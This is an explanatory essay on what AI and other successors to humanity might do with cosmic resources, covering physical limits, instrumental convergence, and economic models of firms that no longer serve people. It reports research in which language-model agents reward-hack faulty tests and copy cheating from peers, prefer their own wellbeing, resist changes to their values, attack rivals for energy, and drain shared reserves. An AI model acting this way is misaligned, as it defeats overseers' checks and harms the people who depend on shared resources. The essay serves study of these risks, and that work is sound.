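# What non-human successors to humanity might do with resources and value

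## Who could succeed humanity, and what they would inherit

A successor to humanity is any non-human agent, population or system that controls most resources after humans no longer do. Recent writing on the subject is mostly about artificial intelligence, but companies run by AI, digital copies of human minds, a later species on Earth or a civilisation from another star could also be successors. Work on what successors would do draws on astronomy, economics, evolutionary theory and moral philosophy. Nobody has ever observed a successor, and some of the answers are much more trustworthy than others. Astronomers have measured the Sun's output, for example, but any claim about what an AI economy would use it for depends on a model and its assumptions.

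### Extinction and replacement

Replacement means any loss of human control to a successor, whether or not humans survive. Machines or some other heir could carry on after people die out. People might also survive while something else takes control, much as horses live on in a world that humans run. Extinction can also happen without a successor. An asteroid or a pandemic could kill everyone and leave nothing able to run a mine or a power station.

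Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, distinguish extinction from two other lasting changes. Lock-in keeps important features of the world, such as a totalitarian regime, in place for an extremely long time. A trajectory change alters how good the world is at every later point, as ending all disease would. The replacement of humanity by non-human successors could cause either change without anyone dying.

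Humanity could also come to an end gradually. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, sets aside sudden catastrophes and considers how this might happen slowly while technology keeps improving. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe one such scenario. Robots replace people as the main producers and consumers of goods, share prices lose their connection with human prosperity, and farmland goes to solar panels because crops earn less. Most of the remaining people starve, though nobody set out to kill them, and humanity eventually goes extinct. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility and attach no probability to it. They list as related work a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, the risk that people slowly lose control over large systems they depend on, such as politics,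 the economy or culture.

### The candidates

A single AI might become so powerful that no rival could challenge it. It could then be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. A world government could also be a singleton. The dominant AI's goals would determine what happened to everything within its reach. If many AIs compete instead, much depends on which of them gather resources and multiply fastest. The competitors might be companies whose managers, workers and customers are all AI systems, operating with company law and bookkeeping carried over from the human economy.

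Digital copies of people would be closer relatives. Bostrom describes making one by freezing a brain, slicing it, scanning the slices, reconstructing the network of neurons in software and running the result on a computer. Such a copy, or upload, might keep the motives of the person it came from, though Bostrom (2012) warns in *The Superintelligent Will* that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. One economically important difference from people is that uploads could duplicate themselves almost at once, so their population might double in days.

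A later species on Earth and a civilisation from elsewhere would both be products of evolution. Bostrom would not be surprised if an alien cared about food, injury and offspring, or about its reputation if it belonged to a social species. An AI need not care about any of these. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, and one of his examples is an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Even aliens that never come near Earth could limit how far the other candidates expand. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how expanding civilisations restrict one another's growth, and found that almost any plausible sighting of one would mean some limit on the observer's own expansion.

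An AI whose goal is to count grains of sand or compute the digits of pi would still be partly predictable, because it would do better at its task if it continued to exist, kept the same goal and had plenty of resources. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably seek them. The thesis does not specify what an agent would do with the resources it collected.

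### Resources and value

A successor's resource trajectory is how much energy and matter it uses over time, and for what. Its value trajectory is how much of what matters morally exists in its world over time, for better or worse. The first is not a reliable measure of the second. Bostrom imagines a society with enormous wealth and structures far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but in which no being is conscious, so there is "nobody there to benefit from it". He judges this society valueless, even though it could use a great deal of energy.

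The example depends on sentience, the capacity to have experiences, such as pleasure and pain, that are good or bad for the one who has them. Bostrom sees no basic moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon, so he would not mourn the replacement of biological humans in itself. He objects to the replacement in his example because the machines feel nothing. This is a moral judgement, and a reader who values knowledge or complexity for its own sake might resist it. Sentience also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a large civilisation full of suffering could be worse than one without sentience.

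### The size of the inheritance

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) extends a classification of civilisations by energy use that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. Ord estimates how much power a civilisation could use at each scale if it captured all the starlight there.

| Source of starlight | Power (watts) | Approximate increase on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | |
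| The Sun's total output | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion times |
| The stars of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 100 billion times |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 billion times |

Humanity controls about 12 trillion watts by Ord's figure, roughly a ten-thousandth of the power in the first row. The last row covers about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* independently estimates that radio signals from Earth will pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars in total, which is near the bottom of that range.

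A successor could have far more energy than the table shows if it could capture the light from matter falling into black holes, as well as starlight. Stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, whereas matter spiraling into a black hole radiates 5.7 percent. But about 98 percent of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or plasma that may be too thin to use. The figures are only rough, order-of-magnitude estimates.

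### Why the stock is finite

The universe may well be infinite, yet ships from Earth could reach only a limited part of it. Gravity holds each group of galaxies together, but the space between the groups is expanding at an accelerating rate.

Light leaving Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, according to Ord's full calculation. The limit exists because space expands as the light travels, so each light year it crosses covers less distance on a map of the galaxies as they now stand. Cosmologists call distances on such a map comoving distances. On the standard model of cosmology, cosmic distances will in the long run double every 12 billion years. If expansion already followed that pattern exactly, the light would cover 8.7 billion comoving light years in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion and 2.2 billion in the 12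 billion after that, and the total would never pass 17.3 billion. The actual limit is lower because space today expands somewhat faster, in proportion, than this assumes.

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the same horizon near 4.71 billion parsecs, or about 15.4 billion light years. The difference between the estimates is small compared with the effect of a ship's speed. A fleet that averages a tenth of the speed of light gets a tenth as far as light would, so it can reach only a thousandth of the matter.

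The reachable region is also shrinking. It loses about three galaxies every year, but it contains so many that waiting a million years would reduce the total by only 0.02 percent. After roughly 150 billion years, nothing will be able to leave the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies bound to it by gravity. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, think it unlikely that even an advanced civilisation could change the rate at which the universe expands.

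All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density, and cosmologists disagree about whether it does. The DESI collaboration, which surveys millions of galaxies, has reported growing evidence that dark energy changes over time. Wang (2025), in *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?*, objected that this claim relies on combining several kinds of data and is not robust. A separate study in November 2025 suggested that expansion is already slowing, but a team led by Phil Wiseman of the University of Southampton has since rebutted it, according to *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026). Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, nevertheless told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was very convinced the universe is expanding differently than expected.

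The dispute matters for a successor's resources only if the departure from the standard model is large. Ord notes that if dark energy thins out but expansion keeps accelerating, the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. If the acceleration stops for good, the fixed horizon disappears. Even then, a successor might not gain unlimited resources, because most matter may decay before anyone reaches it and other civilisations would claim their own shares.

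### The history of the idea

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler had signed "Cellarius". Butler applied Darwin's theory, published four years earlier, to machinery. He asked what would replace humans as the dominant creature on Earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected people to survive as something like domestic animals, probably well treated, since machines would need them for maintenance and reproduction. Butler ended the letter by demanding that every machine be destroyed. He later used the material in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

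Butler could hardly imagine machines that reproduced without human help, but the roboticist Hans Moravec could. In *Mind Children* (1988), he forecast that machines would match human intelligence within forty years. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture would no longer depend on human biology and would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next.

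Later authors paid more attention to what would drive such a process and whether it would be desirable. The economist Robin Hanson argued that economic and evolutionary pressure would push a species spreading outwards to use more and more of its resources for further settlement, which he called "burning the cosmic commons". In his 2004 paper, Bostrom worried that competition might favour minds that lack consciousness or have nothing they enjoy.

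### Forecasts over very long spans

AI has been hard to forecast even over decades. Moravec (1998), looking back on *Mind Children*, admitted that the household robots he had hoped for still did not exist. He projected that thousand-dollar computers would reach humanlike competence in forty years, the same wait he had projected a decade earlier. As of late 2026, AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research into new AI systems. People still build the chips and power stations these systems run on, so the self-reproducing machines Moravec described do not yet exist.

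Neither energy use nor population can grow exponentially forever, because the speed of light limits how fast a civilisation can reach new resources. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) quotes Kardashev's calculation that energy use growing by 1 percent a year would equal the Sun's output after 3,200 years and the output of 100 billion such stars after 5,800. But the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so no one could collect the light of all its stars in that time. Another 2,100 years of the same growth would require the starlight of the whole reachable universe, most of which lies billions of light years away. Bostrom makes the general point that a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains resources only as a power of the time elapsed, whereas a population that copies itself can grow exponentially.

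Haqq-Misra and colleagues note that forecasters have methods for looking years or decades ahead, but no general method for centuries or millennia. They built ten scenarios for the next thousand years, and only one had growth rapid enough to lead to interstellar expansion. They assigned no probabilities to the scenarios, so this isn't evidence that expansion is unlikely. They also left out human extinction.

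Physical limits are a more reliable guide over such spans, since they bind every successor whatever it wants. The other main guide is selection arguments. Suppose successors differ in how much they spend on growth, pass this trait on to their copies or offspring, and compete freely. Those that spend the most on growth will then tend to end up with most of the resources, even if nearly all successors initially had little interest in expansion. The argument doesn't depend on predicting what any particular AI will want. It fails if a singleton suppresses the competition, or if those that spend less on growth can keep what they have.

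## Which human values and habits AI successors would take over

Competition can only favour aims that some successors already have, so it matters where an AI gets its aims. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the programs behind present AI assistants. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of mostly human writing. They then train it further by rewarding it for giving answers that people like and for completing tasks. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which plan, use software and act over many steps with little supervision. This evidence applies mainly to successors descended from systems like these, but a successor might instead descend from something quite different.

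### Human text

A model that imitates human writing learns what people praise, fear and want, and how they bargain, hoard and make excuses. It hasn't experienced the circumstances that gave people those wants, such as going hungry or raising a child. Researchers disagree about whether it acquires the wants or only learns to describe them.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. Receiving a pet parrot was on the list, and so was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then tested whether a single ranking could account for each model's choices. They gave every outcome x an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicted the chance that the model would choose x over y as

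Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

Larger models also agreed more with one another, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training text. GPT-4o discounted delayed money along a hyperbolic curve, steep at first and then flatter, as people tend to do. Its choices also implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. Even if these values came from human text, few people would want to pass them on. Such a model may deny having these preferences when asked outright.

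A model's choices between imaginary outcomes might not affect anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven newer models had coherent rankings, which predicted 94 percent of the choices held back for testing. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. AI judges that did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Telling the models directly to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 percent of the time.

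The preferences therefore appeared in choices but did not visibly motivate effort. This offers limited reassurance about successors, because deciding how to use a star's output would be a choice.

### Reward for finished tasks

Training an AI on tasks teaches it to pursue whatever the grader measures. If a company rewards an AI for closing customer complaints, the AI may learn to aim for closed complaints without learning that the purpose was to help customers. One result is reward hacking, in which an AI earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. A successor trained mostly this way might keep pursuing the human economy's targets long after the people they served were gone.

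Some dispositions are hard to trace to any reward. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models choices between tasks and made them start work on whichever task they picked. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. They chose the shorter one more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The gap was wider in more capable models, even though developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

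The same models preferred technical and scientific work to real estate, and Wang and colleagues found nothing in the models' training to explain this. Almost all of the models also favoured questions that invited the kind of text they produce when free to write anything, which the paper calls "leisure". The researchers built those questions from the models' own free writing, so the models may have been choosing the text they were most likely to produce. An aversion to sorting lists could well come from human text, where people complain about such work. The low ranking of real estate is harder to explain, and it suggests that a successor could have tastes that no human chose or shares.

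### Deliberate design

Developers could also choose a successor's values on purpose. Bostrom notes that if they are competent enough to give it a lasting goal, the best prediction is that it will pursue that goal. Any values they forget to specify or cannot agree on may be lost.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose that if extinction approaches slowly, for example through climate change or incurable viruses, people should prepare humanoid robots that learn human characteristics by imitation and carry on what is valuable about humanity. They admit that choosing the characteristics would be very hard and suggest leaving the choice to a machine-learning algorithm. But someone would still have to decide what the algorithm learns from and what counts as a good selection.

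Mazeika and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale by simulating an assembly of citizens from US census data, collecting its preferences and retraining a model to match them. The model's political bias fell, including in situations not in the training. Developers can evidently change the preferences a model expresses, but it is unknown whether the change would last through many generations of AIs building other AIs. In the same study, larger models expressed a stronger preference against outcomes in which their values changed.

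### Institutions and other AIs

An AI can also take over the standards of the organisation it works in. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that code could pass only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. Four of 68 agents cheated. When the instructions kept the ban but also mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. AI successors that kept human accounting rules or sales targets might likewise do whatever satisfies them, even when it is forbidden.

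Institutions also determine whose behaviour gets copied. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for games in which selfishness benefits the individual but harms the group. They requested selfish strategies in some prompts and public-spirited ones in others. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude earned more. When the users' agents played in large groups, selfish strategies took over and total welfare fell. The models could write cooperative strategies well, so the result came from the copying rule. Selection among firms works similarly, as the next section explains.

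AIs can also learn directly from one another. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid found that a single teammate's example could lead agents to break a written rule. When the team's record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The example showed agents a method that worked and that the group tolerated.

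The habit often did not last, though. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of a comparison group. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on their second problem. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid's models could not change permanently because their parameters stayed fixed. Successors that trained new models on the records of old ones might preserve such habits, but these experiments do not test that.

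### Why different aims lead to the same means

An AI's aims may matter less to how it treats resources than all this suggests. According to Bostrom, Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives" unless something counteracted them. Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns, but file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

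According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals have the same reasons to stay in existence, keep their goals and gather resources. If an agent's goal changed, it would stop working towards the original one, so for software that can copy itself, keeping the goal may matter more than keeping any particular copy. Most agents would also want better reasoning and technology, because these raise their chance of achieving their goals.

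Technology strengthens the case for gathering resources in two ways. An agent with mature technology could turn almost any matter into whatever it needed, such as computers, defences or living things. It could also expand with little effort, because once it had built one successful self-replicating probe, the probe's descendants could settle much of the reachable universe without further resources from the agent.

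Bostrom argues that impatience alone would not make an agent stop expanding at some point, because distant expenses would matter as little to it as distant rewards. Suppose the agent multiplies the value of anything t years away by δᵗ, where δ is less than 1. Launching a probe in year t uses resources worth c, and k years later the probe brings in resources worth b. Today, the agent values the expense at cδᵗ and the return at bδᵗ⁺ᵏ, so the launch is worthwhile whenever bδᵏ is greater than c. This condition doesn't depend on t, so if a probe is worth sending now, an equally good one will be worth sending in a hundred million years.

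The delay k still matters, however, and between stars it can be very long. An agent that discounts by 1 percent a year would accept a 1,000-year delay only if the return were more than 23,000 times the investment. For a 10,000-year delay, the ratio would have to exceed 10⁴³. Very patient agents and agents that don't discount at all would expand, but many impatient ones would not get beyond the nearest stars.

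The argument also weakens when a goal is short-lived. An AI that only wants to finish sorting a file this afternoon gains nothing from existing tomorrow. It is less clear that the argument weakens when a goal is local or easy to satisfy. Bostrom observes that an agent interested only in its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences for the planet, or computers to plan how to use the planet. He also imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck the count, because each check makes success slightly more certain.

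An agent would acquire resources without limit to check its work only if checking used up nothing it cares about. Suppose the paperclip-maker starts with a 1 percent doubt that it has succeeded, each check has a 50 percent chance of catching and correcting an existing mistake, and each check uses up something worth a millionth as much to it as success. The expected gain halves with each check, and after 13 checks the expected gain from another is smaller than the loss. Even if each check uses up very little, the agent would therefore stop acquiring resources after a brief delay.

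An agent that starts late may also find that rivals have already claimed everything within reach, and Bostrom concedes that nobody fully understands the strategy of an agent that suspects it has powerful competitors. His thesis is most convincing for an agent that has long-range, open-ended goals, can expand easily and has no equals. Even then, it doesn't specify what the agent would use the resources for. An agent that wanted more digits of pi and one that wanted more songbirds might both launch probes, but they would use their galaxies very differently.

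The argument needs AIs to value some things as means to ends, and present models do this to some extent. Mazeika and colleagues described 20 situations in which one state could lead to a good or a bad result, and larger models increasingly rated that state by its likely result. Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, and larger models tended to be more averse to gaining power by force. These findings come from stated choices, which are weak evidence about what an AI would do with real power.

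### Shared resources

An agent that wants to last has a reason to take resources, but also to avoid exhausting those it depends on. Several research groups have tested how AI agents handle this conflict. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation that most later work starts from. In its fishery version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately decides how much to catch, and the group then sees all the catches and discusses them. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. Starting from a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or ten tons each. If the stock falls below five tons, it never recovers. In other versions, the agents are shepherds whose sheep each eat a hectare of grass a month, or factory owners who pollute a river.

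Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models of the time over 12 simulated months. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource to the end in 53 percent of its runs. Most models never did, and the smaller ones usually used it up in the first month. The researchers attributed most failures to agents not working out how their catches would affect the group over time. Agents lasted longer when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

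If poor foresight was the problem, better models should do better, and under easy conditions they do. Curvo (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the extra prompt, while small ones failed without it. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents draw on a pool of money that doubled each round. Among equals, GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run. When Borah made one agent a king, who moved last and could take everything left, GPT-5 lost the pool every time. GPT-4o preserved it even with a king. Each condition had only five runs, but the contrast is large.

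In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents from eight models write their own laws for the fishery as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of runs that ended without starvation from 52.5 to 75 percent, although the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, the laws hardly helped.

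| Experiment | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues, GPT-4o | Settled group: 53% | Greedy newcomer joins: 33% |
| Borah, GPT-5 | Equal agents: 100% | One agent is king: 0% |
| Rehm, eight models with their own laws | Enough fish for all: 75% | Too few fish for all: 2.5% |

The figures are the share of runs in which the group lasted all 12 rounds, and for Rehm's experiment also the share in which nobody starved. Rehm traced the failures to the voting. Agents often proposed exiling a member so that the rest could eat, but they passed only 1.6 percent of the proposals whose preview named a victim. In a controlled test, voters approved the same exile law 8 percent of the time when the preview named who would go, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would happen later. One sentence of framing could raise agents' willingness to remove themselves from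 2.5 to 91 percent, so their attitude to sacrifice was not fixed.

Other institutions helped more. Rehm's groups survived more often under fatal scarcity if they began with a reserve of 100 units, mostly because they shared it out. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) found that adding elections to GovSim increased survival time by 128.6 percent. Promises are less dependable. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a fishing game in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 promised to catch nothing and then caught five fish after noticing that the others had left room for it. In another round it promised to catch two and took none because it did not trust the reported total.

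In what may be the most relevant experiment for successors, the agents had no leader, no laws and no way to talk. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, told each of four copies of the same model to keep its own electricity supply going. Each copy had a private battery and could draw on a shared reserve, which refilled fastest when it was half full. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in a total of 180 runs. In the main comparison, they varied only how quickly the reserve refilled.

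All three models preserved the reserve when it could replace at least 11 kilowatt-hours a night, but drained it when the most it could replace was 9.17. The shortfall below the half-full level averaged 39 to 58 percent, depending on the model, and the agents later had to buy more energy from the grid. They could have avoided this by switching off some appliances or storing less for themselves. The researchers calculated that even entirely selfish players would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round at 95 percent of the one before. At 90 percent, they would have drained it about as badly as the worst of the three models did.

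So an AI that tries to keep running will not necessarily conserve the resources it runs on. It is much less certain how far this applies to an unsupervised successor. Most of the models in this experiment and in Rehm's were small, cheap versions, and running out had no consequences for them outside the simulation. The experimenters also fixed the rules, whereas a real successor could build another power source, redesign itself to use less or move elsewhere, and it might have centuries to learn from its mistakes. It would also have no experimenter to limit the damage.

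### Survival under scarcity

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a 30-by-30 grid where moving used energy and agents that ran out died. The design follows Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures competing for food. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Their instructions explained these actions but gave them no goal. When food was plentiful, agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced and their numbers grew exponentially.

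In a harsher test, two agents stood side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83 percent. In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through lethal poison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 went through the poison every time.

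Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives language models survival habits. The percentages are consistent with only about six trials per condition, so the differences between models are uncertain. When the prompt described the two-agent test as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 percent, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not change. GPT-4o may have been continuing a familiar kind of story about two starving strangers, in which case the habit depends on the story. A successor running real power stations could still do great harm while acting out such a story, but its behaviour would be harder to predict than that of an agent with a steady instinct to survive.

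### Human-like or alien

Lavazza and Vilaça believe that even a rogue AI that wiped out humanity would carry forward much of what people had been and done, because people made and taught it. The experiments give this view some support. Current models discount the future much as people do and avoid dull work. They also follow the example of their peers, which Vaid compares with research on human conformity.

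*Losing the Future*, an essay on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about superintelligence, predicts by contrast that a feature of human minds will survive into the far future mainly if something wants it there. Its authors know of no law by which gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, tends to produce a mind that cares about others or values happiness. The chess computer Deep Blue played well without feeling anything, and they suspect that a superintelligence could likewise do without consciousness. If forced to give a number, they would guess that the chance of a superintelligence caring about consciousness is significantly less than 50 percent.

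People who expect AI successors to have human values and people who expect alien ones disagree partly about whether knowing human values leads to having them. A model needs a detailed picture of what people want in order to predict their writing, but it could have that picture without sharing those wants, as a con artist does. Present models are somewhere between knowing human values and having them. Their preferences are coherent and partly human, but don't make them work harder, and adding a sentence that frames the situation differently can reverse how they act. Those who expect alien values can also accept that an AI would inherit some human ones. *Losing the Future* considers an AI that kept the human liking for happiness but lost the dislike of monotony, and might fill galaxies with tiny identical brains in constant pleasure. An AI with human-like values could do harm in a different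 way, by using up resources as people have done with many fisheries.

They also disagree about whether early values would last. Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals applies to whatever goals they have at the time. An AI that still had mostly human values when it became able to resist change would have a reason to defend them, but it would defend other values just as firmly if training on tasks and on other AIs' work had already replaced the human ones.

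## An economy that no longer serves people

Companies need people's labour, and people spend most of their pay on what companies make. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop does much to keep economies serving human needs. By their figures, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and payments for labour stayed near 60 percent for over a century. AI could break the loop by doing the work. Production might then continue, and even grow, with no human workers, customers or owners.

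### Wages

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) models an economy in which machines can do anything a worker can. Output Y depends on technology A, ordinary capital K, human labour L and machines M:

Y = A F(K, L + M)

F is the rule that turns inputs into output. Because it adds people and machines together, no employer will pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same work. Factories can keep building machines, so both kinds of labour become plentiful and wages fall. Output keeps growing because people are the only input in fixed supply, and machines can replace them. The result depends on machines replacing people in every task, physical and mental.

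Wages might rise for a long time before they fall. The economist Anton Korinek, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a lecture from December 2025, describes a simulation in which automation makes the remaining human work more valuable until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, after which wages plummet. Korinek offers this as a possibility, not a forecast.

Current figures on labour's share of income therefore prove little. Pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, and their share has fallen since about 1970. This measure leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60 percent above. Trade, market power and the business cycle can also change it, and much of the income that doesn't go to workers still goes to human shareholders. A high labour share wouldn't be reassuring either, if wages can hold up until shortly before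 they collapse.

### Pueyo's thought experiment

Those shareholders might also lose their income. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Pueyo (2018) asks which firms would come to dominate if engineers could make AI pursue whatever goals they set, firms let it make their decisions, and governments barely regulated markets.

The argument starts from a view that several schools of economists share: firms in capitalist markets tend to maximise their growth, and they grow mainly by reinvesting retained earnings, the profits they keep. For all firms together, retained earnings are

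RE = F(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

| Symbol | Meaning | Where competition would push it |
|---|---|---|
| F | Value of everything firms produce | Up |
| R | Natural resources used | Less per unit of output, though perhaps more in total |
| L | Human labour | Probably towards zero |
| K | Capital, including intelligent machines | Up |
| w | Wages | To bare subsistence, or to zero if machines are cheaper |
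| i | Dividends and interest paid to households | Towards zero |
| δ | Rate at which capital wears out | Down, unless rivals force quick replacement |
| g | Taxes, net of what governments pay back | Towards the cost of services that firms want |

Each of R, L, K, w, i and δ is a list, since there are many kinds of resource, job and machine. Production also depends on the state of the environment.

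Nobody has to intend this outcome, because a firm that pays less to workers, owners and governments has more to reinvest, so it grows faster and makes up more of the economy each year. Pueyo expects firms with no effective owners, or whose only owners are other firms, to outcompete those that pay households. Dividends between firms cancel out because one firm's payment is another's income. Governments that compete for investment would find it hard to tax firms to fund anything the firms didn't need.

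Pueyo is less sure that human work would disappear. Human bodies are made of common elements that nature recycles, whereas today's machines need metals that are getting scarcer. People might therefore keep some jobs that need little strength or intelligence, while AIs replaced senior managers.

### A firm that pays dividends and a firm that doesn't

Suppose two firms each start with capital of 100 and earn a yearly profit of 10 percent of their capital after wages, depreciation and taxes. Firm A pays half its profit to human shareholders and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 5 percent a year. Firm B reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent.

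| Year | Firm A's capital | Firm B's capital | A's share of the total | A's yearly dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 5 |
| 50 | 1,147 | 11,739 | 8.9% | 57 |
| 100 | 13,150 | 1,378,061 | 0.9% | 658 |

After a century, Firm A is a negligible part of the economy, as Pueyo's argument implies. Yet its shareholders receive more than 130 times their initial dividend. They become poor only if something they need stays scarce while the economy grows. If the supply of energy were fixed and its price rose in proportion to the two firms' combined capital, the final dividend would buy about a fiftieth as much energy as the first.

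The size of the payout also matters. If Firm A paid out only 1 percent of its profit, it would still hold 48 percent of the capital after a hundred years. Its share would take about 5,000 years to fall to 1 percent, and no economy could grow by 10 percent a year for that long. Competition over a fixed stock of resources could still reduce its share after growth stopped. In a very rich economy, a payout of 1 percent of profit might support everyone alive.

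Shareholders could take nothing out of the firm for a century and keep their claim on it, and it would then grow as fast as Firm B. Human ownership alone therefore doesn't slow a firm's growth, though owners who spend the profits put it at a disadvantage. Pueyo's conclusion about dividends follows only if people also lose the power to collect what they own.

### Demand without customers

If people have no wages or dividends, it is unclear who would buy anything. *Mathematical Analysis of Money in the Scope of Austerity* (2013) argues that a single company can replace its workers with robots and go on selling because other companies still pay theirs. If every company replaces its workers, nobody can buy the goods and the companies go bankrupt.

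The same work considers a way out, which is that robots also consume. They need electricity, cleaning and new arms, which one company can sell to another. Suppose 100 machines can mine, refine and assemble enough to build 15 new machines a year, while 5 wear out. The stock then grows by 10 percent a year and every product has a buyer, though no person eats, wears or enjoys any of it. Pueyo likewise expects demand to consist almost entirely of firms' investment, which "would serve no purpose" beyond making firms grow.

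Economists already count spending on machines as demand. What seems strange about the machine economy is that the investment never leads to consumption. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, removes the distinction by treating people and machines alike. Both absorb resources to maintain themselves or multiply, and both supply work. Total output Y then equals what people absorb plus what machines absorb:

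Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y

Nothing in the equation requires Xʰ to be more than zero. Nor does absorbing resources require consciousness.

This answers the objection that a machine economy is impossible, but it doesn't show that ours would turn into one. As households lost their income, bakeries and airlines would fail, which might cause banks and machine-makers to fail too. Pueyo concedes that if every firm maximises its own growth, the whole economy won't necessarily grow as fast as possible.

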